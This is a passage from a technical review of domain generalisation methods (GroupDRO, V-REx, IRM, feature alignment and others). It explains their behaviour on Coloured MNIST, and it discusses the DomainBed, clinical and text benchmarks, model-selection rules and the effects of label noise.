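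On Coloured MNIST, GroupDRO learns to rely on colour, as the min-max rule does, and reweighting the domains cannot prevent this. In convex problems, the GroupDRO solution is also optimal for some fixed weighting of the groups, and in any mixture of the two training domains, colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of examples, which is above the 75% threshold. GroupDRO needs at least one group in which the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land.

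Like reweighting, GroupDRO has little effect once a model fits the training data perfectly, because no group then has a higher loss than the others. On CelebA with standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit by penalising large network weights much more heavily. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8% because it fit the common groups but not the rare one.

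Even then, the gap between training and test accuracy is larger for small groups. In Waterbirds it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the group's size and *C* is a tuned constant. The smallest group has 56 images and the largest about 3,500, so the added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group.

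### V-REx: equal losses across domains

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, go beyond mixtures of the training domains by allowing negative weights. If the domain with 80% colour agreement has a weight of 2 and the one with 90% has a weight of −1, the colour rule's weighted error is 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, which is worse than shape's 25%. These are the errors the two rules would have in a domain with 70% colour agreement, although nobody has collected such data. Weights of 8 and −7 give the reversed test domain, where colour has an error of 90%. The assumption is that the target differs from the sources in the same direction as the sources differ from each other, but possibly by much more.

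Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version more stable. V-REx adds a penalty on the variance of the domain losses:

Σ_e R_e(*f*) + *β* · Var(R_1(*f*), …, R_m(*f*))

Here *m* is the number of training domains and *β* ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With *β* = 0, V-REx is ERM. If we use error rates as the loss, the objective is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.0025*β* for the colour rule and 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 for the shape rule, so the shape rule has the lower objective once *β* exceeds 80. Choosing it raises the error rate from 10% to 25% in one training domain and from 20% to 25% in the other. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy on the reversed domain and GroupDRO 22.3%, though V-REx's settings were tuned on that domain.

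Equal losses imply a causal model only under fairly strong conditions. Krueger and colleagues assume that the inputs include all direct causes of the label, that domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the label is equally noisy for every input. In a linear model with three different interventions on each input variable, equal losses then mean the model must use the true causes. The proof needs three because the interventions that leave a wrong model's loss unchanged must solve a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, considered the theory behind V-REx insufficient and proposed a slightly different penalty, with a theory-based rule for setting its strength.

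The condition on noise matters when, for example, two laboratories measure the same quantity but one has a poorer instrument. Even the correct formula has a higher loss on that laboratory's data, and V-REx can reduce the difference in loss by making predictions worse for the other laboratory.

### IRM: one classifier that is optimal in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tolerates the poorer instrument, because it compares the best predictions across domains instead of the losses. Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. The two-level problem is

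min over Φ and *w* of Σ_e R_e(*w*∘Φ)

subject to: for every training domain *e*, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than *w*.

Suppose that Φ keeps only the colour. A red image has label 1 with a probability of 90% in one training domain and 80% in the other, so a classifier that outputs probabilities cannot be optimal in both. If Φ keeps colour and shape, an image on which both point to label 1 has that label with probabilities of 96% and 92%, so the constraint fails again. If Φ keeps only the shape, the probability is 75% in both domains and the constraint holds. (The loss has to depend on confidence for this to work. If only the error rate counted, "red means 1" would be the best use of colour in both domains, and IRM would accept it.)

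Solving the two-level problem directly is hard, since every candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with an approximation called IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction itself and *w* is just a number fixed at 1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + *λ* · (d/d*w* R_e(*w*·Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether multiplying all predictions by a common factor would lower the loss in domain *e*. If it would, *w* = 1 is not optimal there. The constant *λ* ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

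With labels of +1 and −1 and the squared loss (Φ(*x*) − *y*)², the best colour rule for the pooled data predicts +0.7 for red and −0.7 for green, and the best shape rule predicts ±0.5.

| Rule | Loss at 90% colour agreement | Loss at 80% | Sum of losses | Sum of squared derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, ±0.7 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.039 |
| Shape, ±0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0 |

The colour rule incurs a penalty in both domains because larger predictions would lower its loss in one and smaller predictions would lower it in the other. When *λ* is above about 12, its total is higher than the shape rule's. A rule that combines both clues has a lower loss and a smaller penalty than colour alone, so a larger *λ* is needed to displace it. As *λ* grows very large, the preferred rule approaches one that uses only shape. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy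 on the reversed domain, compared with 73.0% for a network that saw only grey images.

If *P*(*y*|*x*) is the same in all domains, the full input already satisfies IRM's constraint, so Φ can keep everything, including a shortcut. Krueger and colleagues therefore expect IRM to do no better than ERM under pure covariate shift. Waterbirds is an example of pure covariate shift, at least in principle.

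### How IRMv1 can miss the invariant solution

IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one common factor would improve them. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues used a two-bit version of Coloured MNIST to show that a model can pass this check without being invariant, even with unlimited data.

The problem appears in a variant of the running example where shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, while colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Suppose a rule always follows shape, but predicts ±0.96 when colour agrees with shape and only ±0.29 when it does not. In both domains, the rule is slightly too confident when colour and shape agree and too cautious when they disagree. Larger predictions would help when they disagree and hurt equally when they agree, so the derivative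 is zero (exactly zero with unrounded predictions).

| Rule | Loss at 80% colour agreement | Loss at 75% | Loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shape with colour-dependent confidence | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Both rules have zero penalty, so IRMv1 selects the second at any *λ*. In a domain with reversed colours, that rule's loss is about twice the shape rule's and also higher than ERM's, which is 0.61. Adding more domains of the same kind would not help, because the derivative is zero at every level of colour agreement. The rule's yes-or-no decisions still follow the shape, so only its confidence suffers in this example. The problem does not arise at the usual shape agreement of 75%, where the shape rule has the lowest loss of all rules with zero penalty. IRMv1's success on the standard version of Coloured MNIST therefore depends partly on how noisy the labels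 are.

### Aligning features between source domains

Alignment methods compare the distributions of features instead of losses or classifiers. The idea is that if features look the same in every domain, a classifier that works on the sources should also work on the target. CORAL penalises differences in the means and covariances of the features:

Σ_e R_e(*w*∘Φ) + *λ* Σ_{i<j} ( ‖*μ*_i − *μ*_j‖² + ‖*C*_i − *C*_j‖² )

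Here *μ*_i is the average feature vector in source domain *i*, *C*_i is the covariance matrix of that domain's features, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) replaces the fixed comparison with a second classifier *d*, which tries to guess the domain from the features:

min over Φ and *w*, max over *d*, of Σ_e R_e(*w*∘Φ) − *λ* L(*d*∘Φ)

L is the loss of the domain classifier *d*, which learns to predict the domain as well as possible. The sign of the gradient from *d* is reversed before it reaches Φ, so Φ changes in the direction that makes the domain harder to predict.

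Neither method penalises a model for using colour alone in Coloured MNIST, because red and green are equally common in both training domains and colour therefore has the same distribution in each. A model that uses both colour and shape does incur a penalty, because the two features indicate the same label in 70% of images in one domain and 65% in the other. With features coded as ±1, their covariance is 0.4 in one domain and 0.3 in the other. A strong penalty therefore favours keeping only one feature, and colour predicts the label better than shape.

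Aligning the features separately within each class solves this problem. Among images with label 1, 90% are red in one domain and 80% in the other, while shape indicates label 1 in 75% of them in both domains. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this class-conditional alignment could in principle solve Coloured MNIST as well as IRM does. It would fail if the mix of digits within a class changed between domains, because it would then penalise the core feature too. Alignment that ignores class has a similar weakness when label frequencies differ. If 10% of patches show tumour in one hospital and 50% in another, features that identify tumours perfectly cannot have the same distribution in both.

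### How many domains, and how different?

IRM succeeds with two training domains on Coloured MNIST, where colour is the only spurious feature. With more spurious features, some combination of them can look stable by chance. Suppose two spurious features average 3 and 1 for label +1 in one training domain, and 1 and 3 in the other. For label −1 the signs are reversed, and the spread is the same everywhere. Each feature varies between the domains, but their sum averages 4 in both, so IRM treats the sum like a core feature. In a target domain where both features average −2 for label +1, the sum predicts the wrong label. Adding a third training domain with averages of 2 and 1 would prevent this error, because the sum would average 3 there and no longer look stable.

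Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove the general version for a simple data model. The label is +1 or −1, the core and spurious features follow normal distributions centred on opposite points for the two labels, and the input is a linear mixture of all features. Only the spurious features' centres and spread depend on the domain. With linear models and unlimited data, IRM and V-REx need at least *d*_s + 1 domains, where *d*_s is the number of spurious dimensions. The result also assumes that training finds the best solution of a non-convex problem. Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier guarantee for linear models also requires a number of domains that grows with the dimension of the input.

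The result is more pessimistic for non-linear models, which can ignore the spurious features in the regions where nearly all the training data lie and use them everywhere else. The penalty depends only on training data, so it is close to zero for such a model. If the target's spurious features are centred far from those of the sources, most target examples fall outside those regions, where the model behaves much like one trained with ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues had left a guarantee for the non-linear case to future work.

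Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, avoid the difficult optimisation. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, works in the data model just described:

1. Compute the average input among examples with label +1 in each domain.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ between domains. Core features have the same average everywhere, so the differences must come from spurious features.
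3. Remove those directions from the data.
4. Train a linear classifier on what is left with ERM.

In Coloured MNIST with features coded as ±1, the average colour for label +1 is 0.8 in one domain and 0.6 in the other, while the average shape is 0.5 in both, so the procedure would remove colour. ISR-Mean still needs *d*_s + 1 domains and would wrongly keep the stable sum above. With *k* classes, the averages of each class add information, so the number of domains required falls to *d*_s/*k*, rounded up, plus 1. For example, ten spurious dimensions and five classes would require three domains.

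ISR-Cov compares covariances and needs only two domains, however many spurious features there are. Two are enough because the data model assumes that all spurious features have the same variance within a domain. If that variance differs between the two domains, one comparison identifies all the spurious features. The method would miss a spurious feature whose variance stayed the same. The guarantees also require unlimited data in each domain. For real images and text, Wang and colleagues apply the algorithms to the features of an already trained network, where the linear model is not guaranteed to hold.

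Salaudeen and Koyejo add a condition to IRM. They assume that core features cause the label and the label causes the spurious features, as in Coloured MNIST, where the colour is chosen after the label. Their method, TCRI, learns two representations, Φ for prediction in new domains and Ψ for whatever else is useful in a particular domain. Training applies an IRM penalty to Φ, and also encourages Φ and Ψ to be independent given the label and to contain together all the information about the label. The last two requirements prevent Φ from keeping only some of the core features. Such a Φ could satisfy the invariance condition and still fail if the missing features shift.

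Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that if Φ meets all the conditions, it recovers exactly the core features. The proof assumes that if Φ includes any effect of the label, predictions will depend on the domain. The stable sum violates this assumption, so the theorem does not remove the need for sufficiently varied domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo also note that the method can confuse the two representations if the spurious features alone yield an invariant predictor.

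In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested how much domains must differ for IRMv1 to help on text. They trained a linear classifier on the output of a fixed pretrained language model, using two domains, and controlled how strongly a shortcut predicted the label in each. When the shortcut was equally predictive in both domains, IRMv1 could not detect it and behaved like ERM. A small difference was often enough to help, and accuracy under a reversed shortcut tended to rise as the difference grew. Across three text datasets and three ways of creating the shortcut, IRMv1 was 7 to 58 points more accurate than ERM when the shortcut was reversed, and 2 to 12 points less accurate when it was not.

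However, these domains were designed to expose the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on sentence pairs by Dranker and colleagues, in which IRM helped little when the domains were ordinary text genres and more when they were designed to differ in a known bias.

The strength of the penalty also involves a trade-off, because a strong penalty can reduce reliance on a shortcut but lower accuracy when the shortcut is absent. In one of Grunenwald and colleagues' tests, the names of two film actors served as shortcuts for positive and negative reviews. ERM's accuracy was 87.0% when the name matched the label and 57.4% when it did not. IRMv1 with a strong penalty scored 72.6% and 67.1% in the same two cases, but its accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

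### Locating a failure

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) measure four error rates to find which part of a method failed, because a poor score on the target is not enough to tell. They treat the last layer of a network as the classifier and everything before it as the representation. The table applies their measurements to two idealised models for Coloured MNIST. Both predict from colour, but only one still has the shape among its features.

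| Measurement | Features contain shape and colour | Features contain only colour |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training domains | 15% | 15% |
| Target error of the best classifier for the target alone | 10% | 10% |
| Target error of the best single classifier for all domains together | 25% | 90% |
| Target error of the trained classifier | 90% | 90% |

The second row is low because a classifier fitted to the target can use the colours in reverse. The increase in error from each row to the next shows where the failure occurs. In the model that kept the shape, most of the error appears in the last step, so the features are good but the classifier uses them badly. Retraining the last layer on suitable data could fix this. In the other model, the error appears one step earlier, and no single classifier on those features works for both sources and target.

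For methods that aim at invariant features, Galstyan and colleagues also measure how well a simple classifier can guess the domain from the features. If the classifier can distinguish the training domains, the features are not invariant even across those domains, usually because the method's penalty was too weak. If it can distinguish only the target from the training domains, the invariance does not extend to the target. They also repeat the comparison within each class, since features can match overall even when those of one class in the training domains match those of a different class in the target. If the features match within each class across sources and target, and the training error is zero, the target error must be zero too. However, verifying the within-class match requires labelled target data.

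The methods failed in different ways on the two datasets. One was a version of Coloured MNIST with five domains, each with its own random pairing of digits and colours. Most methods, including ERM, learned features that were invariant across the training domains but not on unseen domains, where the error was usually above 80%. The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between features and domain. With the right penalty strength, its features were also invariant on the unseen domains and its error there was 9%, but stronger penalties destroyed useful information and raised even the training error.

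On Camelyon17, features were about as invariant across the unseen hospitals as across the training hospitals, but this did not lower error. The largest part of the better models' error came from features that did not separate tumour from normal tissue well, even with a classifier fitted to the unseen hospital. Features became more invariant during training, even with ERM, and their quality on unseen hospitals became unstable at about the same time. Galstyan and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other.

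They then froze the features of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only the last layer. ERM's error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, close to the estimated minimum of 6.2% for those features. IRM and GroupDRO did no better, at 8.1% and 7.8%. The earlier network had started from random weights, so some of the improvement may come from the pretraining rather than from freezing the features.

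## Do domain generalisation methods beat plain training when both are tuned fairly?

Krueger and colleagues tuned V-REx on the same reversed domain of Coloured MNIST that they used for testing, which is impossible when a model will be deployed on an unknown target. A fair comparison must give every method the same tuning effort and specify which data are used to choose between candidate models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a decade of domain generalisation papers and found that tuning was inconsistent and that some papers did not explain how settings were chosen, so they reran the experiments themselves.

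### DomainBed

DomainBed compares ERM with eight DG methods on seven datasets: Coloured MNIST, MNIST with digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees, and five other image collections (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet). The methods are IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL, DANN, C-DANN, MMD, Mixup and MLDG. C-DANN applies DANN within each class, and MMD aligns feature distributions using a different measure of distance from CORAL's. Mixup trains on blends of images from two domains. MLDG is designed to learn how to generalise from one training domain to another.

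For every method and every held-out test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty), trained a model with each, and picked one. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, and trained 45,900 networks in total. They picked the models by three different rules:

1. **Training-domain validation.** Set aside 20% of each training domain, pool these parts, and pick the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
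2. **Leave-one-domain-out.** Train several models with the same settings, each time leaving out one training domain and testing on it. The settings with the best average are then used to train on all the training domains. This assumes that sources and target are draws from a common distribution over domains.
3. **Oracle.** Pick the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the target domain.

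Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid benchmarking method, because it uses target labels. They limited it to one evaluation on the target domain per hyperparameter combination and did not allow early stopping.

The table gives accuracies in percent, first averaged over all seven datasets and then on the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST alone.

| Method | Average: training-domain | Average: leave-one-out | Average: oracle | Reversed: training-domain | Reversed: leave-one-out | Reversed: oracle |
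|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 37.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.8 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 10.5 | 22.8 | 50.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 29.3 |
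| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 | 40.5 |

No method's average is more than one point above ERM's under any of the rules. This was a turning point for the field, because earlier papers had regularly reported improvements over ERM. With training-domain validation, ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). They attribute this mainly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They add that competing methods might gain as much from the same changes, so the older results are not necessarily wrong.

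The ranking depends on the model-selection rule. With training-domain validation, ERM comes third of nine and IRM eighth. With the oracle, IRM comes second and ERM sixth. Most of these differences in the averages are too small to mean much, but the differences on the reversed domain are large enough to matter.

### How the selection rule decides the result on Coloured MNIST

With training-domain validation, every method scores about 10% on the reversed domain. A model that follows colour is about 85% accurate on the pooled validation data and a model that follows shape about 75%, so this rule selects a colour-following model whenever there is one among the 20 candidates. Even if IRM produced an excellent shape-based model, the rule would discard it. The 10% therefore reflects the selection rule and is almost no evidence about IRM.

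Holding out one training domain at a time for validation does not help when the colours are reversed in the target. A colour-based model trained on either of the two training domains does well on the other, so validation again favours models that rely on colour.

The rule also works badly when the reversed domain is among the training domains, which is the easy case for ERM. Suppose the training domains have 80% and 10% colour agreement. A model trained only on the first learns to follow colour and is 10% accurate on the second, while a model trained only on the second learns the opposite and is 20% accurate on the first. The average is 15%, whereas a model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule would favour settings under which training barely works. This probably explains why ERM scores about 46% on the two ordinary target domains with this rule, compared with about 73% with training-domain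 validation.

With the oracle, IRM reaches 65.2% and ERM 30.0%, while guessing would give 50%. The apparent gains of GroupDRO and C-DANN still leave them below 50%, and MMD, at 50.2%, does no better than guessing. IRM is the only one of the nine methods that clearly uses the shape.

The oracle gave IRM and ERM 20 accuracy figures each, so it did not favour IRM unfairly, even though only IRM has a penalty strength to tune. A more serious objection is that the oracle needs target labels, which the user of a DG method is not supposed to have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a DG algorithm is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. This seems right for IRM on Coloured MNIST, where the method works only for someone who already has a way to recognise a good model.

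### What the average hides

Whether any method beats ERM on average over many datasets is a separate question from whether any method beats it when a spurious correlation reverses. The claim that nothing beats ERM, for which people often cite DomainBed, conflates the two.

In the oracle results, IRM beats ERM by 35.2 points on the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST, but by only 0.3 points on average across all seven datasets. The methods are nearly equal on Coloured MNIST's other two test domains, so IRM's lead on that dataset is 11.7 points, which adds 1.7 points to its seven-dataset average. On the other six datasets, IRM is on average 1.8 points worse than ERM, mostly because of DomainNet, where IRM scores 36.0% and ERM 41.6%.

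The first claim, that no method wins on average, holds up well in DomainBed. The second, that no method wins under a reversed correlation, is false if target labels are available for model selection. If only the training domains are available, it is true on Coloured MNIST, for the reason given above. (Whether the other six datasets contain much spurious correlation at all is a separate question.)

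### Separate scores for the two kinds of shift

Ye and colleagues avoided the mixed average by scoring datasets with diversity shift (new kinds of input) separately from datasets with correlation shift. They compared ERM with 15 other methods, again trying 20 random hyperparameter combinations for each. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, because they expected it to make differences between methods easier to see.

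No method was best on all four datasets with diversity shift, and the best method on each beat ERM only slightly. ERM scored 81.5% on PACS, against 82.8% for the best method. The corresponding scores were 63.3% and 63.8% on Office-Home, 42.6% and 43.6% on Terra Incognita, and 94.7% and 95.5% on Camelyon17.

The datasets with correlation shift were Coloured MNIST, a modified CelebA, and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles). The table shows the accuracy of selected methods, in percent. RSC mutes the features a network relies on most, so that the network has to learn others.

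| Method | Coloured MNIST, reversed | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| V-REx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| MMD | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| GroupDRO | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| RSC | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |

For Coloured MNIST and CelebA, Ye and colleagues selected models using the test domain. They argue that training-domain validation may be improper under correlation shift, because very high training accuracy then often comes with low target accuracy. Their Coloured MNIST results are close to DomainBed's oracle results. ERM scored 29.9% in one study and 30.0% in the other, and IRM scored 60.2% and 65.2%.

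Ye and colleagues gave each method a point for every dataset where it beat ERM and subtracted one for every dataset where it lost. No method had a positive total for both kinds of shift. This scoring is generous, because a win seems to require only a difference larger than the uncertainty of ERM's own result. That uncertainty rounds to zero on PACS, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as a win there.

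Only V-REx and GroupDRO had a positive total for correlation shift, in both cases entirely because of Coloured MNIST. GroupDRO scored 32.5% there against ERM's 29.9%, both far below chance. On CelebA none of the 15 methods beat ERM by this standard, and on NICO only RSC did. So the large gains under correlation shift come from one artificial dataset, even when models are selected using target labels.

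### Shortcuts of adjustable strength in hospital data

Experimenters can also add a shortcut of controlled strength to real data, as a middle way between Coloured MNIST and natural photographs. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) did this with records of 30,680 intensive-care patients from hospitals across the United States. The model uses data from the first 48 hours to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The study trained on three regions, tested on the South, and used patients from hospitals with no recorded region as a separate validation domain.

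The simplest shortcut was an extra input that copied the true label but was flipped with a probability that depended on the region. At the strongest setting, it matched the label for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation domain and 10% in the South. This closely resembles Coloured MNIST, but with medical records instead of digits. At weaker settings, the average agreement in training was 70% or 50%.

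Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with seven DG methods, choosing models on either the training regions or the validation domain. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Average agreement in training | ERM, chosen on training regions | DG methods, chosen on training regions | ERM, chosen on validation domain | DG methods, chosen on validation domain |
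|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.317 to 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.612 to 0.733 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.660 to 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.684 to 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.845 to 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.845 to 0.868 |

An ERM model trained without the extra input scores about 0.87. At 50% agreement, the shortcut is useless on average and ERM loses almost no performance, as expected from the Coloured MNIST threshold. At 90% agreement, when models are selected using the training regions, all seven DG methods beat ERM but still do worse than guessing.

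Zhang and colleagues conclude that DG methods help only when the spurious correlation is extreme, and then only to a limited extent. The results support the limited benefit more clearly than the need for an extreme correlation. With models chosen on the validation domain, the best DG method leads by about the same margin at 70% agreement (0.060) as at 90% (0.055). Picking the best of seven methods always slightly overstates the lead.

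The choice of validation data mattered much more than the choice of method. At 90% agreement, changing the validation data raised ERM from 0.305 to 0.678, while the best DG method gained less than 0.1 over ERM when both were validated on the training regions. The validation domain doesn't have to be the target; here it was one where the shortcut had stopped working but had not reversed.

A second kind of shortcut fits the conclusion about extreme correlations less well. Zhang and colleagues shifted patients' admission weights by random amounts, on average upwards for those who died and downwards for survivors, and reversed the directions in the South. With the larger shift, little difference between regions, and models chosen on the training regions, ERM scored 0.209 and the best DG method only 0.234. With half that shift and more difference between regions, ERM scored 0.556 and the best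 method, Xie and colleagues' V-REx variant RVP, scored 0.655. The greater variation between regions also helped ERM, which had scored 0.388 with the same average shift and less variation.

The third test comes closest to how a spurious correlation might arise in a hospital. Zhang and colleagues removed patients until 60% to 80% of the men and 5% to 15% of the women in each training region had died, compared with 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the South. With models chosen on the training regions, ERM scored 0.766 and the DG methods scored between 0.750 and 0.782. When the model also received gender as an input, ERM fell to 0.652 and the best DG method reached 0.657. The correlation reversed and varied between regions, as IRM requires, but no DG method beat ERM by more than 0.016.

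Without any added shortcut, the results look much like DomainBed's. On the intensive-care records, ERM trained on the other regions did slightly better in the South (0.879) than a model trained in the South (0.852), so there was hardly any shift to correct. For chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues trained on two US collections and tested on one from another country. ERM averaged 0.862 over eight diagnoses, and the best DG method averaged 0.857.

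### Noisy labels

IRM does very well on Coloured MNIST but rarely does elsewhere. One possible reason is the benchmark's 25% label noise, which makes shape a weaker clue than colour. Qiao and Low (2024) argue in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that noise also harms ERM in another way, by making shortcuts easier to learn from finite data.

Their argument concerns linear models with more features than training examples, which can fit any training set by memorising individual examples. Suppose there are *n* examples, noise flips a share *η* of the labels, and the spurious feature agrees with a share *γ* of the original labels. A classifier based on the core feature gets all the original labels right, so it has to memorise only the flipped ones, a share *η*. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorise a share

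(1 − *γ*)(1 − *η*) + *γη*

because it is wrong when exactly one of the two things happens: the feature disagrees with the original label, or the label has flipped. The difference between the two shares is (1 − *γ*)(1 − 2*η*).

With 1,000 examples, a spurious feature with *γ* = 0.95 and no noise, the core classifier memorises no examples and the spurious classifier memorises 50. With 25% noise, they memorise 250 and 275, so the core feature's advantage falls from 50 examples to 25.

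This matters because gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Memorising adds to the weights, but so does using the core feature, which Qiao and Low assume to be harder to learn. If *C* is the average cost of memorising one example, the spurious classifier has the smaller weights, with high probability, whenever

‖*w*_core‖² − ‖*w*_spurious‖² ≥ *n*(1 − *γ*)(1 − 2*η*)*C*

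where the left side compares the weights that each classifier puts on its own main feature. Stronger correlation and more noise both make the condition easier to meet. More data makes it harder to meet, so collecting more examples helps the core feature.

IRM and V-REx discourage memorisation. Once a prediction becomes very confident, a strong IRMv1 penalty reverses the direction of the update and makes the prediction less confident. ERM has no penalty that does this. GroupDRO slows memorisation but does not prevent it in a long training run.

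Qiao and Low varied the label noise in Coloured MNIST. As they expected, ERM kept up with the DG methods when there was almost no noise, but its accuracy fell much faster than that of IRM and V-REx as noise increased. The simple threshold for pooled data is consistent with this result. If colour agrees with the final label 85% of the time, shape is the better clue until noise exceeds 15%. The standard dataset has 25% noise, which puts it in the range where ERM fails.

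They then flipped 10% of the labels in real datasets. They treated each group as a domain in Waterbirds and CelebA. In two further versions, Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, they formed two domains with different proportions of the minority groups, which is closer to what someone without group labels might have. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with models chosen on data from the test distribution.

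| Dataset | Label noise | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0% | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 61.4 | 61.9 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| CelebA | 0% | 88.1 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| CelebA | 10% | 63.1 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| Waterbirds+ | 0% | 81.5 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Waterbirds+ | 10% | 64.6 | 65.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| CelebA+ | 0% | 71.7 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 73.9 |
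| CelebA+ | 10% | 65.4 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 69.9 |

Noise hurts every method, and in most rows IRM loses at least as much as ERM. V-REx comes out ahead in the two noisy versions with two domains, by 2.0 and 4.5 points, which might be a small sign of the predicted effect. Qiao and Low see no clear evidence that resistance to noise improves results on real data, which is a fair reading of the table as a whole.

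Three details of the set-up weaken the result. ERM here gives every domain equal weight, so in the first four rows it is the group-balanced training that already did well for Idrissi and colleagues. When each group is a domain, every domain contains only one label, and it is not obvious what invariance IRM could find across them. In the versions with two domains, the strength of the spurious correlation differs by less than two percentage points, compared with ten in Coloured MNIST, so IRM and V-REx had little variation to use. Qiao and Low also report that their GroupDRO results are well below those of Sagawa and colleagues, which suggests that 20 random settings can miss good ones.

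On PACS and three other DomainBed datasets with added noise, Mixup did best, closely followed by ERM.

### Newer results on text

In 2026 experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, IRMv1 beat ERM under reversed shortcuts, which at first seems to challenge the findings above. They built the shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted a neutral word that matched the label in 70% of texts in one training domain and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they inserted no words and instead discarded texts until some property, such as length, correlated with the label. The table gives percentage accuracy on the reversed data for ERM, then IRMv1.

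| Shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

The middle row needs caution because it conflicts with another result from Grunenwald and colleagues. In their search over four penalty strengths, ERM outperforms IRMv1 for this shortcut on all three datasets and at every noise level. They don't explain the contradiction. For the other two shortcuts, the search results match the table.

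That search chose the penalty strength by accuracy on the reversed data, which is oracle selection. The oracle probably mattered less than in DomainBed, because all four strengths beat ERM by a wide margin for the inserted word with 20% label noise. Someone who suspected a reversal could have chosen any of them without target labels. But they would have had to ignore training-domain validation, which would have selected ERM in all nine cases because ERM was more accurate on the training distribution.

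Label noise has the same effect here as on Coloured MNIST. The test used news articles with an inserted word, and IRMv1 was run at the strength used in the main experiments. Without label noise, ERM had 80.7% accuracy on the reversed data and IRMv1 had 73.3%, so plain training did better even though the shortcut had reversed. With 25% noise, ERM had 30.9% and IRMv1 had 80.5%.

These results confirm the exception to ERM's success and extend it from coloured digits to text. They don't change the finding about averages, because Grunenwald and colleagues tested only cases with a known shortcut. They also did not compare IRMv1 with GroupDRO or other alternatives.

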